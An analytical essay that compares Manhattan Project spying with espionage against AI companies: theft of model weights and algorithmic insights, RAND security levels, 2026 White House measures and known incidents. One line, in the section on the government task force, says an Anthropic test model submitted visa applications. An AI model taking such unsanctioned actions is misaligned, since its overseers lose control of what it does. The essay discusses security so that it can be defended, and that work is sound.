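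Substitutes such as distilled copies probably reduce the demand for stealing models that are already on sale and increase the demand for stealing unreleased models and training methods. They do less to reduce theft by a government that wants to know what its adversary's military can do, because such a copy will not reveal that.

### Has Washington made the companies more like a state programme?

The American government has drawn much closer to the AI companies in 2026. In May the Department of War, formerly the defence department, announced agreements with eight of them to use their technology on its classified networks, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026). In June President Trump signed an order under which the government seeks a month's access to advanced models before release. The period was 90 days in an earlier draft, according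 to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). Los Alamos now runs OpenAI models on a supercomputer for national security research, according to CSIS.

On 29 September Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's term for AI. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX promised internal controls, audits and oversight by their boards. The accord is voluntary (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as an instruction to press ahead, project optimism and "police yourselves". In December the companies agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the month and set January dates for standards on controls and for board reviews (Stan, 2026, *White House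 says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*).

Five days after the signing, Trump announced an AI task force called the Super Intelligence Force. The director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission head it (Ruberry, *Trump unveils AI task force*, 2026). Its charter, adopted on 15 October, gave it 120 days, until about 12 February 2027, to work out how the government should handle AI. The task force also commissioned a report on risks to cybersecurity, risks in biology, and the control of models (Gold, *White House's AI task force gets to work*, 2026).

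The part most relevant to espionage is a planned reporting system. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reports that it should give the government early warning of breaches and hacks at AI companies, as well as jailbreaks, in which users get round a model's safeguards. If companies report promptly, officials could notice one attacker trying several firms in turn, which no single firm can see. The army and the FBI had no such shared view in the 1940s. But the task force's first case involved an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications, and its first meeting did not discuss new laws or rules.

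These steps narrow the difference from the Manhattan Project only a little. Companies still compete, and they still decide whom to hire, what to release and how much to spend on security. Their employees can still leave for a rival. Microsoft and Amazon, whose data centres run models for OpenAI and Anthropic, are not among the six signatories. The companies are hiring former intelligence officers, as Constantin reports, but separately. The difference could narrow further if the White House makes the commitments binding, which Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* says it is considering.

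Closer ties with government may also increase espionage pressure. When a company's models run on classified military networks, foreign intelligence services have a new reason to study them. Sharing models and data with government laboratories gives spies more places to steal from, and CSIS warns that attackers who cannot get into a hardened laboratory will look for a less secure partner. A central collection of breach reports would be worth stealing too, since it would show which companies had been easiest to break into.

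Responsibility in Washington is also still divided. The June order's section on releasing advanced models securely assigned tasks to the Treasury, the NSA, CISA and others (Federal Register, 2026). The FBI investigates spies, and a defence undersecretary is building the new reporting system.

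## How does stealing model weights differ from stealing a bomb design?

Klaus Fuchs gave his courier a description of the plutonium bomb in June 1945, and the Soviet Union tested a copy in August 1949. It spent most of those four years finding uranium, building reactors and making plutonium. Someone who steals a file of model weights could run the model within days, given suitable computers. Weights are therefore more rewarding to steal than a bomb design, although they lose value as newer models appear. Algorithmic insights are much closer to bomb designs, because a thief still has to build a model with them.

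### From stolen papers to a Soviet bomb

An atomic bomb can use highly enriched uranium or plutonium. The simplest design fires one piece of uranium into another. In a talk about *Red Cloud at Dawn*, Gordin (2010) singled out one stolen fact as crucial: this design fails with plutonium, which goes off too early. Explosives have to squeeze the plutonium inwards instead, a method called implosion. Fuchs and Ted Hall both told the Soviet Union about implosion.

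Plutonium suited the Soviet Union better than uranium for a bomb. Enriching uranium was slow and expensive, and the country was short of good ore, but a reactor could make plutonium from ordinary uranium. Accounts differ on how much detail the spies supplied. Gordin said they passed on only the basic idea of implosion, with no formulas or dimensions, while a review of his book in the Jackson Free Press credits Fuchs with detailed information on the Nagasaki bomb. In 1946 the physicist Yuli Khariton wrote the specification for a Soviet bomb similar to the Nagasaki one, according to the Presidential Library's *The first Soviet atom bomb was tested*.

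The Soviet Union then needed uranium. According to Gordin, in *How Long Until Armageddon?*, an American-led trust under General Groves controlled 97% of the world's known supply, most of it from the Belgian Congo. Few people had ever looked for uranium, because it was mainly used in yellow pigment and most thought it was rare. The Soviet government had ordered uranium mining in November 1942, but still had very little when the war ended. Chernyshev (2025), who works at the Russian nuclear weapons laboratory in Sarov, argues that because of this shortage, deciding earlier to speed up the project would hardly have brought the bomb forward. His account is openly patriotic, though he also calls intelligence "paramount" for the years up to 1945.

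In 1945 Soviet scientists found more than 100 tonnes of uranium oxide in Germany, and Khariton later recalled Kurchatov saying that it had saved about a year. Mines in East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Soviet Central Asia also supplied uranium.

The Soviet Union was also short of specialists. Chernyshev counted only about 140 physicists working on nuclear physics at the main Soviet institutes at the end of 1945, along with just over 100 specialists in the chemistry of radioactive materials. By 1949, new university departments were turning out 760 specialists a year.

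Kurchatov started Europe's first reactor, a small experimental one, on 25 December 1946. The first Soviet reactor for producing plutonium opened in the Urals in mid-1948, and the first plutonium metal followed a year later. At the end of 1949 the Soviet Union had 19 kg of plutonium, while American reactors had made about 950 kg.

Beria had his scientists check the stolen papers repeatedly and set up separate laboratories so that one could test another's results. *Contingencies of the early nuclear arms race* (Schweber, Wellerstein and colleagues, 2011) describes how German scientists recruited after the war formed the core of a parallel project. Only the heads of very large laboratories and their deputies could read the spies' material, and they had to sign a promise not to share it. Many Soviet physicists were shocked to learn in the late 1980s how much their country had stolen.

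The last check was the test itself, on 29 August 1949. It worked, and it destroyed the only bomb the Soviet Union had.

### How much time did the spies save?

Holloway estimated that the Soviet Union would have built a bomb in 1951 or 1952 without spying, which means that the spies saved it two or three years. In November 1950 Gordon Dean, the chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, said that Fuchs had saved the Soviet Union between one and two years, according to the newspaper report *Great Help Given Russia by British Spy*. The Federation of American Scientists (1994) cited estimates that all the spies together saved about two years.

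Gordin, who is more sceptical, thinks the Soviet Union would probably have built the bomb "in not much longer" without its spies, because so much information was public. In *Red Cloud at Dawn* he leaves open whether spying saved any time, given how much work went into checking the stolen papers, but he grants that it reduced uncertainty a great deal. He also told Schweber and colleagues that he resists reasoning about what would have happened otherwise. That caution is fair, and it applies both to Holloway's figure and to Gordin's own "not much longer", since both are expert judgements and not the output of a model.

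A bomb needs both a design and fuel, so it can't be ready until both are. The Soviet Union had its first plutonium metal in mid-1949 and tested the bomb that August. If Soviet designers working alone would have finished in 1948, the stolen design saved no time, because they would still have had to wait for the plutonium. If they would have finished in 1951, it saved about two years.

The American experience suggests that Soviet scientists could have been late with a bomb design if they hadn't stolen one. Los Alamos learned in 1944, from the first plutonium made in a reactor, that the simple design would not work with plutonium, and then took about a year to produce an implosion bomb. Soviet scientists could have discovered the same problem once their experimental reactor had made a little plutonium. Georgy Flerov, who had written to Stalin about the bomb, had helped discover the effect that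 causes it. So they might have had a design by 1949 or 1950. But the stolen papers also covered reactors and uranium, and without that information the fuel could have been late too.

The second Soviet test, on 24 September 1951, gives some support to Holloway's date. That bomb was an improved Soviet design, though its makers had by then learned from copying the American one. A saving of one to three years seems reasonable, and the evidence doesn't allow a much narrower range. Checking a design is usually easier than inventing one, though Gordin is right that checking took a lot of effort.

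Forecasts of espionage should consider that a government may pay a lot to know that an expensive project will work, even if stolen papers don't help it finish sooner. A stolen bomb design could at most remove one cause of delay, and the Soviet Union still had to build the industry to make a bomb.

### What can a thief do with a weights file?

Stealing weights is more like stealing a finished bomb than stealing a design. Gordin thinks a terrorist group would find it very hard to build a bomb, but reasonably easy to steal one if it knew where to look. But a thief can copy a weights file any number of times, while a bomb explodes only once.

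*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) singles out weights for protection because they combine the results of the computing power, data and better algorithms that go into training. It cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief who has the weights needs only the model's architecture (its internal structure) and enough computing power to run the model. An engineer could remember the architecture, and a thief might work it out from the file.

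Someone who steals a model's weights avoids the cost of training it but still has to pay to run it. RAND put the cost of running a model at less than half a cent per thousand tokens. At that price, the $78 million reportedly spent on training GPT-4 would pay for more than 15 trillion tokens. These figures are for older models, and newer ones can cost far more to train and to run.

The thief can also check the file quickly. If the company already sells access to the model, the thief can ask the stolen copy and the commercial version the same questions and compare their answers. A company might plant a faulty copy for thieves to find, and some hidden flaws could survive testing, so a cautious government would still examine the file carefully, but it could repeat its tests as often as it liked without destroying the file.

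The number of chips a thief needs depends on what the thief wants to do with the model. Suppose the weights take up 2 terabytes and each chip has 141 gigabytes of memory, as Nvidia's H200 does. Two servers with eight chips each could then hold one copy, with a little memory left over for running it. That might be enough for a small team looking for weaknesses in an enemy's software. A company that wanted to sell the model to millions of people would need far more chips.

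Weights also lose value as training becomes more efficient. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, another RAND report (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), notes that the computing power needed for a given level of performance in language models halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, if a model took $100 million of computing to train, a rival could match it two years later for $12.5 million, even if chips had become no cheaper.

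An old model is as capable as it was when it came out, so if it could help someone make a weapon then, it still can two years later. Newer models reduce its value most for companies and governments that want to keep up with the leader, which would have to steal again after each major release. The Soviet Union needed the plutonium bomb design only once, but a government that relied on stolen weights would have a reason to keep spies and hackers on the same companies for years.

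### Are chips like uranium?

Anyone who steals an AI model needs chips to run it, much as the Soviet Union needed uranium to build a bomb, and the United States and its allies control much of the supply. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes most of the world's advanced chips, and ASML, a Dutch company, is the only maker of the machines that print their finest patterns. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, although it has changed the rules several times.

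The Soviet Union could overcome a uranium shortage by mining more. Gordin has argued that the best way to control nuclear weapons is to control uranium. The physicist Frank von Hippel, reviewing Gordin's book in American Scientist (2010), called that a mistake, because uranium is everywhere and a country could even extract it from seawater. A country that cannot buy advanced chips, however, has to build one of the most difficult manufacturing industries in the world.

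In other ways chips are easier to get than uranium was in 1945. Companies sell them in huge numbers for civilian use, smugglers can carry them across borders, and a customer in one country can rent them in another. China also makes its own AI chips and already has large data centres. Running a model doesn't use up the chips, so an existing data centre can switch to a stolen model. A shortage of chips limits how many copies of the model a thief can run, whereas the shortage of uranium kept the Soviet Union from building even one bomb.

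A chip shortage can even make a rival more tempted to steal weights, because it hinders training a model much more than using one. Suppose that training a model takes 100,000 chips for three months, and that a rival has only 10,000. The rival would need 30 months to train the model. But if each copy of the finished model runs on 16 chips, the rival could run 625 stolen copies at once.

The United States and Britain tried to keep the Soviet Union from getting the best uranium ore, but reports from its spies helped Soviet scientists build a plutonium bomb, for which poorer ore was good enough. Export controls on chips are likewise weaker if rivals can steal model weights.

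### No courier and many attempts

Atomic spying put people in danger. Harry Gold travelled to New Mexico twice to collect papers from Fuchs. Gold later received a 30-year prison sentence, and Fuchs received 14 years.

A hacker who steals a file remotely needs no courier and can work from a country that won't extradite them. If an attempt fails, the attackers may lose some time and a method the company now recognises, but probably not a person. A government can therefore make many attempts, including several at once. AI Frontiers describes how hackers might attack a project's computers while spies recruit its staff and other specialists tamper with its equipment.

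If each of 100 independent attempts has a 2% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.98^100, or about 87%. Real attempts are rarely independent, because a defence that stops one will often stop similar ones, and a company that notices an intrusion can fix the weakness. But an attacker who loses little by failing doesn't need a high success rate, whereas a KGB officer who approached 100 Los Alamos scientists would have been caught long before reaching the last one.

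Spies also have more ways to steal model weights than they had to steal a bomb design. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list 44 routes to a company's secrets, most of them taken from RAND's earlier report on weights. They include software flaws, stolen passwords, bribery, blackmail, surveillance, break-ins and compromised suppliers. Any one of these may be enough, so a company that defends well against hackers can still lose its secrets through an employee or a supplier.

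The size of a weights file helps the defender, as Brundage argues. Sending 2 terabytes takes about four and a half hours at one gigabit per second and about six months at one megabit per second. But Sella Nevo, who led RAND's study of weights, told AI Frontiers that nobody can put a model online and be sure that outsiders cannot extract sensitive information, including the weights.

Remote attempts are cheaper and safer for the attacker, but they can still fail. The number of attempts is also a poor guide to how much a government cares about a target, because it may care very little about a company it adds to a list of hacking targets, but has to care a good deal to send a spy to New Mexico.

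### Algorithmic insights as bomb designs

An algorithmic insight can be as short as the key fact about plutonium. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that some of the most important insights, such as the attention mechanism behind the transformer, are simple enough to leak through an overheard phone call. A thief still needs chips, data and skilled engineers to use them, much as Soviet scientists needed reactors and plutonium to use what Fuchs told them.

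Their example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, a way of training models on people's judgements of their answers. Someone who stole the idea before it was published would not have had a working model, but could have used it to make every language model they trained more helpful. In this respect an insight can be worth more than weights, which give the thief only one model. But it can become worthless overnight if someone else discovers or publishes it.

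Checking a stolen insight is harder than checking stolen weights, because the thief has to train a model to find out whether the insight works. Even then, a method that helps a small model may not help a large one. Kurchatov's scientists had the same problem when they repeated work described in the stolen papers.

The RAND researchers define five security levels to help companies protect insights. Each level includes the measures from the levels below it and builds on the matching level for protecting weights.

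| Level | Whom it should stop | Examples of what it adds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | Private test versions of models, software that detects intruders |
| 2 | Professional opportunists | Encrypted devices, sharing only with those who need to know, exit procedures for leavers |
| 3 | Criminal groups and insiders | Formal compartments, screening of new staff, no personal devices for research |
| 4 | Routine operations by leading cyber powers | Networks cut off from the outside, two-person access, strict travel rules |
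| 5 | Most of those powers' top-priority operations | Security clearances, no remote work, living quarters on site |

The first two levels are mostly ordinary good practice. Reaching the fourth or fifth would change how a company works and might require government help. Even for level 5, the researchers say only that someone could "plausibly" claim it would stop most top-priority operations.

Level 5 resembles Los Alamos, with its on-site housing and travel limits, but is stricter in that nobody may work in more than one of the most sensitive compartments. Such a rule would probably have reduced what Fuchs could steal at Los Alamos, where scientists could talk across specialisms, but it might also have delayed the bomb. The RAND researchers acknowledge the same difficulty in AI research, where people often need to combine ideas from several areas.

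The levels are based mainly on the judgement of 20 experts who took part in a workshop in May 2025 and in later interviews. No one has tested them against a record of real attacks. The experts largely agreed that people are the main weakness, but they disagreed about expensive physical measures, such as soundproofed rooms and shielded buildings. Most experts from intelligence thought these measures essential against states, while some from ordinary cybersecurity doubted they were worth the cost.

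### The skills that spies cannot copy

Some of what experts know is what the philosopher Michael Polanyi called tacit knowledge, skill that is hard to write down. A technician could learn from a stolen report why a bomb needed implosion, but would still need practice to shape plutonium. The Soviet Union had to develop such skills itself, with help from the German specialists it recruited.

AI researchers have tacit knowledge too. They learn to sense which ideas deserve an expensive training run and why a run is going wrong. A spy can copy a training recipe but will struggle to pass on that judgement. Hiring an experienced researcher is a better way to get it and is often legal.

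Tacit knowledge probably protects AI companies less than it protected Los Alamos. The companies keep much of their work in code, messages and records of experiments, including failed ones. A thief who took several years of these records could learn some of what the staff had learned from experience. The protection also depends on the thief's own abilities, so it is stronger against a country with few experienced researchers than against China.

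The judgement needed to train a model does little to protect its weights, because whoever trained the model has already used that judgement and the file contains the result. Running a large model still takes skill, but engineers all over the world have practised on open-weight models.

### Does spying matter less if progress comes from scale?

Some researchers think today's methods could lead to transformative AI just by training much larger models with more computing power. If they are right, a rival that already knows the methods and lacks only chips has little to gain from stealing another idea, but that doesn't necessarily mean spying as a whole will matter less.

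This argument is largely right for algorithmic insights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that better algorithms have been helping about as much each year as tripling computing power would, while the computing power used to train the leading models has grown about fivefold a year. Because the two effects multiply, we can compare them by their logarithms. Algorithms account for log 3 / (log 3 + log 5), or about 41%, of the combined growth, and computing power accounts for the other 59%.

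Suppose a rival has a third as much computing power as the leader. Stealing a year's worth of insights it lacks would roughly close the gap. A rival with a thirtieth as much computing power would need about three years' worth, and the leader may not have that many secrets left to steal. A larger gap therefore gives a rival less reason to steal insights, but some reason remains because a threefold gain is still useful.

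The argument fails for weights because they already contain the result of the scaling. If the cost of training a leading model rises from $100 million to $10 billion, a thief who copies the weights saves 100 times as much. The file may grow too, but copying it still costs little compared with training the model. The more that progress depends on huge training runs, the more a rival gains by stealing the resulting weights.

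The exception is the computing power people use to run a model. Many models now give better answers when they work on a problem for longer, and users can have many copies work together. Stealing the weights doesn't give a thief the chips needed for this extra work. If companies get more of their future progress this way, stolen weights will be less useful to a country with few chips and more useful to one with many.

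### Is there more to gain than in 1945?

An attacker's expected gain from one attempt is roughly p × V − C, where p is the chance of success, V is the value of what it would get, and C is what it spends and risks by trying, including the safety of its people. Weights have a higher V than a stolen bomb design because they work at once and the thief can copy them freely. A shortage of chips lowers V for anyone who wants to run the model at scale, but makes skipping the training more valuable. Newer models lower V over time and give attackers a reason to steal again. Remote theft lowers C, while limits on moving large files lower p.

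Stealing algorithmic insights differs less from stealing a bomb design than stealing weights does. Attackers can also steal insights remotely, and a good insight can improve several generations of models. But the value of an insight, V, still depends on the attacker's own chips and researchers, as the value of Fuchs's papers depended on Soviet reactors and physicists.

The higher reward for stealing weights supports the forecast of greater espionage pressure, and it may attract new attackers as well as make existing ones try harder. A country without reactors had little use for the plutonium bomb design in 1945, whereas a small country or even a criminal group with a few servers could find some use for a stolen model.

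## What does the known record show about attacks on AI companies so far?

Foreign hackers have targeted AI companies and people connected to them, and insiders have stolen some of the companies' secrets. But the public evidence is too thin to show whether espionage pressure has risen as models have become more capable. The evidence consists of known attempts, confirmed thefts, official warnings and company spending on security. Attempts come closest to measuring pressure, though the public learns only of those that someone detected and chose to disclose. Confirmed thefts are evidence of how much has been taken. Warnings and spending show how worried officials and executives are, often for reasons they don't make public.

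### Emails, borrowed names and false applicants

In 2024 a hacking group that OpenAI suspected of working from China posed as a ChatGPT user who needed help and sent OpenAI staff emails with malicious attachments. In October of that year, OpenAI reported that its defences had kept the emails out of staff's work accounts. The attempt is good evidence of interest in the company but weak evidence that it was a high priority, because such emails take very little effort to send.

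A hacking campaign that became public in October 2026 targeted AI policy experts. *Suspected Chinese hackers posed as US AI insiders, Proofpoint says* (Stan, 2026) describes the security firm Proofpoint's findings. In February the hackers posed as a senior Anthropic employee and asked an analyst at an American think tank for feedback on the military use of Claude. From July they posed as two former American officials and invited experts to join a fake AI policy panel or help with a Senate report on export controls. In later messages, they sent malware or tried to trick people into giving up their passwords.

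Proofpoint linked the group to China through its malware, servers and choice of targets. China has repeatedly denied American allegations of hacking. The hackers approached fewer than ten people, and Proofpoint thinks they wanted to learn how the United States makes policy, not to steal technology. They used Anthropic's name as a disguise, and the company does not seem to have been the target. The group had been targeting American and Japanese think tanks, universities, law firms and defence companies since at least 2025, so it may simply have added AI experts to its existing targets.

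On 26 October, Anthropic submitted its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a company must file before selling shares to the American public. In a passage quoted by Constantin, the company warned, "We have been and expect that we will continue to be targeted" by people applying for jobs under false identities. Anthropic also warned that state-backed actors and competitors could put pressure on staff after they join. The statement about applicants is stronger evidence because it describes something that has already happened.

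Still, Anthropic's warning about false applicants leaves out who they were and whether any were hired. American prosecutors have brought several cases over North Koreans who took remote technology jobs under false names, largely to earn wages for their government. Some of Anthropic's false applicants may also have wanted a salary more than secrets. The filing devotes 90 pages to risk, according to ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026). Investors can sue a company for omitting a risk, so its lawyers have good reason to mention nearly everything.

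A rise in known attempts would not show that attackers are trying harder, either. Suppose attackers make 100 attempts on a company every year, and the company notices 10% of them. If it hires better investigators and notices 30% the next year, known attempts triple from 10 to 30, although the actual number hasn't changed. A fair test would compare counts from before and after a major model release, made with the same methods and equal effort. No company has published such figures.

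### Has anyone stolen a leading model?

By early December 2026, no company or government had publicly confirmed that a foreign state had stolen the weights of a leading AI model. Two cases come fairly close, but neither involves a known spy. In 2023, someone posted Meta's LLaMA weights online after Meta had shared them with researchers. In January 2024, someone posted a compressed version of a model from the French company Mistral. Mistral's chief executive described it as an old model and said an employee of an early customer had leaked it.

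There are confirmed thefts of other secrets. Linwei Ding took Google's files on AI supercomputers in 2022 and 2023. The New York Times reported in July 2024 that a hacker had broken into an internal OpenAI forum early in 2023 and stolen details of the company's technology from employees' discussions. The hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its models. OpenAI told its staff and board in April 2023. It did not tell the public or the FBI, because it thought the hacker was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government.

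All of these incidents happened between 2022 and early 2024, when models were much weaker than they are now. Some later thefts have probably not become public yet, so the dates are weak evidence that theft fell as models improved, though better security may have prevented some thefts. The alleged recordings at OpenAI in 2026 would be a recent exception if prosecutors prove their case.

### Official suspicions and the Nvidia affair

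Officials can see intercepted messages and other secret evidence, so their warnings deserve some weight. But outsiders cannot check that evidence, and officials may want to win support for a policy. One such warning, the September advisory on distillation, mostly concerned customer accounts rather than break-ins.

*The hottest job in AI right now may be counterintelligence* (Ma, 2026) reports that the chipmaker Nvidia became the centre of an espionage scandal in November 2026. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, reportedly admitted to an affair with a woman whom American officials suspect of spying for China. She was an executive at Megaspeed, a company that has faced questions about its purchases of Nvidia chips. According to press reports, officials believe that China's Ministry of State Security recruited her and that surveillance showed her passing information to Beijing. China denied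 any espionage. Nvidia's board opened an investigation but did not think anyone had compromised company secrets or national security.

Huang resigned, and Nvidia reinstated him on 23 November. According to NPR, the board said his return posed no security risk, citing input from the government. Huang disputes that the woman was a Chinese asset. He testified to the Senate on 3 December. A Justice Department official said then that the department had no evidence of wrongdoing by Huang or Nvidia, according to Newsweek. Lawmakers signalled that their own investigation would continue.

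If the officials are right, Chinese intelligence had a source very close to the head of Nvidia, which supplies most of the chips for advanced AI. That would be evidence that the attackers considered the company a high priority, because such a relationship takes patience to cultivate. But nobody has publicly identified a stolen secret, and Nvidia's plans and its dealings over export controls are different targets from model weights. Such approaches are also hard to count. Eric O'Neill, a former FBI counterintelligence operative, told Fortune that they rarely begin with a request for secrets. They may start with a business introduction, drinks or a dating app, and most people who meet that way are not spies.

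Officials and companies do not always share what they know. *Nvidia spying allegations test Washington's defenses against tech espionage* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that military investigators say they are helping companies guard against foreign spies, but some executives call the help one-sided. Harris and Harris (2025) found that leading AI companies were not getting regular threat updates from the intelligence agencies. A company may therefore report few attacks partly because it does not know which unexplained incidents were attacks.

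### Why are AI companies hiring former spies?

The clearest rise in the public evidence is in companies' hiring for counterintelligence work. Ma reports figures on the number of people hired, which Reuters compiled from Revelio Labs, a tracker of companies' workforces.

| Company | 2024 | 2025 | 2026, to about 12 November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 9 | 14 | 33 |
| OpenAI | – | 9 | 22 |
| Nvidia | – | – | 16 |

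At the same pace, Anthropic would hire about 38 people in all of 2026 and OpenAI about 25, each nearly three times its 2025 total. Most salaries are between $200,000 and $500,000. Demand may be higher than these hiring figures, since a security consultant told Reuters that too few people have relevant experience.

The companies have grown quickly too. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Unveils IPO Filing Showing Soaring Sales And AI Risks* (2026) describes rapidly growing sales, and Anthropic took in $33.2 billion in the nine months covered by its prospectus. A company with more staff, offices and customers needs more security people even if each employee is no more likely to meet a spy. If Anthropic's whole workforce had also nearly tripled in a year, its counterintelligence hiring would only have kept pace with the company's growth. The table would be more useful if it also showed total hiring.

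Former intelligence officers can also help a company win business. Intelligence Online's *Ruée du secteur de l'IA vers les anciens du renseignement* (2026) connects the rush to hire them with contracts from the Pentagon and intelligence agencies, which it describes as a lifeline for AI companies whose stock-market values are threatened. Their security work also goes beyond catching spies. An Anthropic job advertisement quoted by The American Prospect covers terrorism, crime and activism as well as states that target AI companies.

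Some of the new measures are plainly meant to counter espionage. Constantin, relaying a Financial Times investigation, reports that OpenAI has put turnstiles and "tented spaces" in its offices, and that Anthropic has recruited from the intelligence agencies to monitor its own staff. At Meta, even senior vice-presidents need approval to visit the building that houses its superintelligence laboratory. These measures would also keep out competitors and curious colleagues, so we can't tell from them which attacker worried the companies most.

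A delay in training is better evidence of serious concern, because a company that delays loses time to its competitors. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026), Anthropic said in its prospectus that it had put off the main training of a new model for more than a month to strengthen its safeguards against theft of the weights. At least one company evidently considered a delay of that length tolerable, although Brundage thought competition would make slow, expensive security untenable.

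Even this does not show that attackers were trying harder. Since 2023, Anthropic's published safety policy has required stronger protection for more capable models, and spending under such a policy will rise with capability whether or not anyone attacks. That is a sensible way to plan for an uncertain threat, but it makes defensive spending nearly useless for testing whether espionage pressure also rises with capability.

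### Is every leading company already penetrated?

Harris and Harris claimed that Chinese intelligence has almost certainly penetrated all the leading American AI companies. They based this mainly on the assessment of one unnamed former defence official with long experience of counterintelligence. They also reported that, during an investigation between 2022 and early 2024, insiders told them that states were regularly stealing the weights of leading models. They did not say which models, when, or how the insiders knew.

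Some of the supporting evidence is weaker than it looks. One researcher described a running joke at their company that it was "the leading Chinese AI lab", because spies were probably taking everything. The joke shows only that staff were worried about security. A former OpenAI researcher thought China had probably got into the company, but he also said he was guessing about what OpenAI's executives believed.

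A former senior intelligence official made a more specific claim, describing secret cases in which China had obtained unpublished Google research and made it widely available to university students. If true, this is direct evidence that China obtained research from one company. But without dates or documents, outsiders cannot tell how important the research was or whether spies were involved. A visiting researcher or a careless colleague could have passed it on.

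Harris and Harris also cite public cases. The emails to OpenAI staff were an attempted attack that failed, at least against their work accounts. The Chinese hackers who obtained a powerful Microsoft key in 2023 are known to have used it to read the email of government officials and others, but not to copy AI models. Harris and Harris wrote that Ding had siphoned secrets to Chinese firms, but prosecutors later offered no evidence of that at his trial, so his case is now less useful.

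Their evidence of poor security is much better. They cite dozens of sources, and as far back as 2020 they received updates on companies' secret training runs despite being outsiders. This shows that a skilled intelligence service could probably get in, but it doesn't establish that one has penetrated every company. "Penetrated" could also mean anything from having one talkative employee as a source to regularly obtaining copies of the weights.

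The word "all" also makes the claim harder to establish. Suppose there are five leading companies, and Chinese intelligence has an independent 80% chance of having penetrated each one. The chance that it has penetrated all five is 0.8^5, or about 33%. Being 95% sure of all five would require being about 99% sure of each. The true requirement is somewhat lower because the same intelligence service would probably use the same methods everywhere, so the cases are not independent. But even if either all five or none had been penetrated, one would still need to be 95% sure of each.

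A thorough search by outside investigators that found nothing at several companies would count against the claim, though it could easily miss someone who had memorised an algorithmic insight. If a Chinese company spent months on a method that American companies had secretly tried and abandoned, it probably had not seen their records. Documents from the attacker's side would be better evidence than either. In 2024 someone leaked files from I-Soon, a Chinese hacking contractor, which exposed many of its targets, and a similar leak from an intelligence service could show what it had obtained from AI companies.

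The distillation campaigns are some evidence against the strongest version of the claim, because Chinese companies that had the latest American weights would have less reason to buy accounts in bulk and send millions of requests through intermediaries. But an intelligence service might keep stolen weights from commercial companies to protect its source, as Soviet officials kept stolen papers from most of their own physicists. Harris and Harris suspected the opposite, at least for algorithmic secrets, and advised the United States to assume that China had stolen all of them and passed them to its leading companies. That assumption may be prudent for someone designing a secure project, but it is not an estimate of how likely the theft and sharing are.

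Security insiders both overestimated and underestimated espionage in the Manhattan Project. Army investigators suspected Oppenheimer, who never became a Soviet source, while the secretary of war badly underestimated what Soviet spies had learned. An experienced official's judgement about AI companies is worth considering, but it would be much more useful if the official explained the reasons for it.

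### How long did the atomic spies stay hidden?

The lack of known spies at AI companies is weak evidence that there are none, because the public didn't learn about several of the atomic spies until decades later. The table's spying dates for Koval and Seborer are approximate and based on when they worked at secret sites.

| Spy | Spied | Investigators identified them | Public learned | Years from start to public exposure |
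|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alan Nunn May | mainly 1945 | 1945 | 1946 | 1 |
| Klaus Fuchs | 1941–1949 | 1949 | 1950 | 9 |
| Ted Hall | from 1944 | 1950 | 1995–1996 | about 51 |
| George Koval | 1944–1946 | mid-1950s | 2007 | 63 |
| Oscar Seborer | 1944–1946 | 1955 | 2019 | 75 |

In September 1945 Igor Gouzenko, a clerk at the Soviet embassy in Ottawa, defected with documents that exposed Nunn May, a British physicist working in Montreal, as a spy. Investigators would otherwise have had little reason to suspect Nunn May, and he might have stayed hidden for years.

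Koval was an American-born agent of the GRU. The US Army drafted him and sent him to Oak Ridge and then to Dayton, Ohio, where the project made polonium for the bomb. He had returned to the Soviet Union by the time the FBI investigated him, and few people had heard of him until President Putin gave him a posthumous award in 2007. Seborer, an engineer at Los Alamos, left the United States in 1951. The FBI learned about him from informants close to the American Communist Party, but its files remained secret for decades.

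Decrypted Soviet cables exposed Fuchs and Hall. Soviet clerks used a codebook to turn words into numbers, then added random numbers from a pad. Nobody can break such a message if the clerks use each page of the pad only once, but early in the war the Soviet Union printed thousands of pages twice. If a and b are two coded messages and k is the page used for both, subtracting one cable from the other removes the page: (a + k) − (b + k) = a − b. American codebreakers could then look for patterns in what remained. They began work in 1943, in a project later called Venona, and started reading parts of KGB cables in late 1946.

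The list of known spies depends partly on which cipher key pages the Soviet Union happened to print twice. The codebreakers could read at least part of about half the KGB cables that passed between New York and Moscow in 1944, but less than 2% of those from 1942. Hall volunteered in October 1944, and a cable reporting his offer the next month gave his real name. If he had volunteered two years earlier, the codebreakers might never have found him.

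American officials kept quiet even after they had identified Hall. The FBI questioned him in 1951, but he did not confess, and prosecutors could not use the cables in court without revealing that the United States had read them. A Soviet agent had already told Moscow about the codebreaking, so the secrecy mainly kept it from the public. Hall continued his career in science.

Unlike the Manhattan Project's investigators, AI companies have computers that can record who opened or copied a file, and a search of old logs can uncover a theft years later. But copying a file leaves the original in place, so nobody will notice anything missing. A company that finds a theft may also keep it private, as OpenAI did for more than a year after the hack of its forum, and a government may want to watch a spy before making an arrest.

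### What can we infer from so few known cases?

Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that an AI company has a foreign spy, and then three years pass without a public case. Of the five atomic spies, only Nunn May became publicly known within three years of starting, so take the chance of exposure in that time as 20%. The chance that the company has a spy is now:

(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5) = 44%

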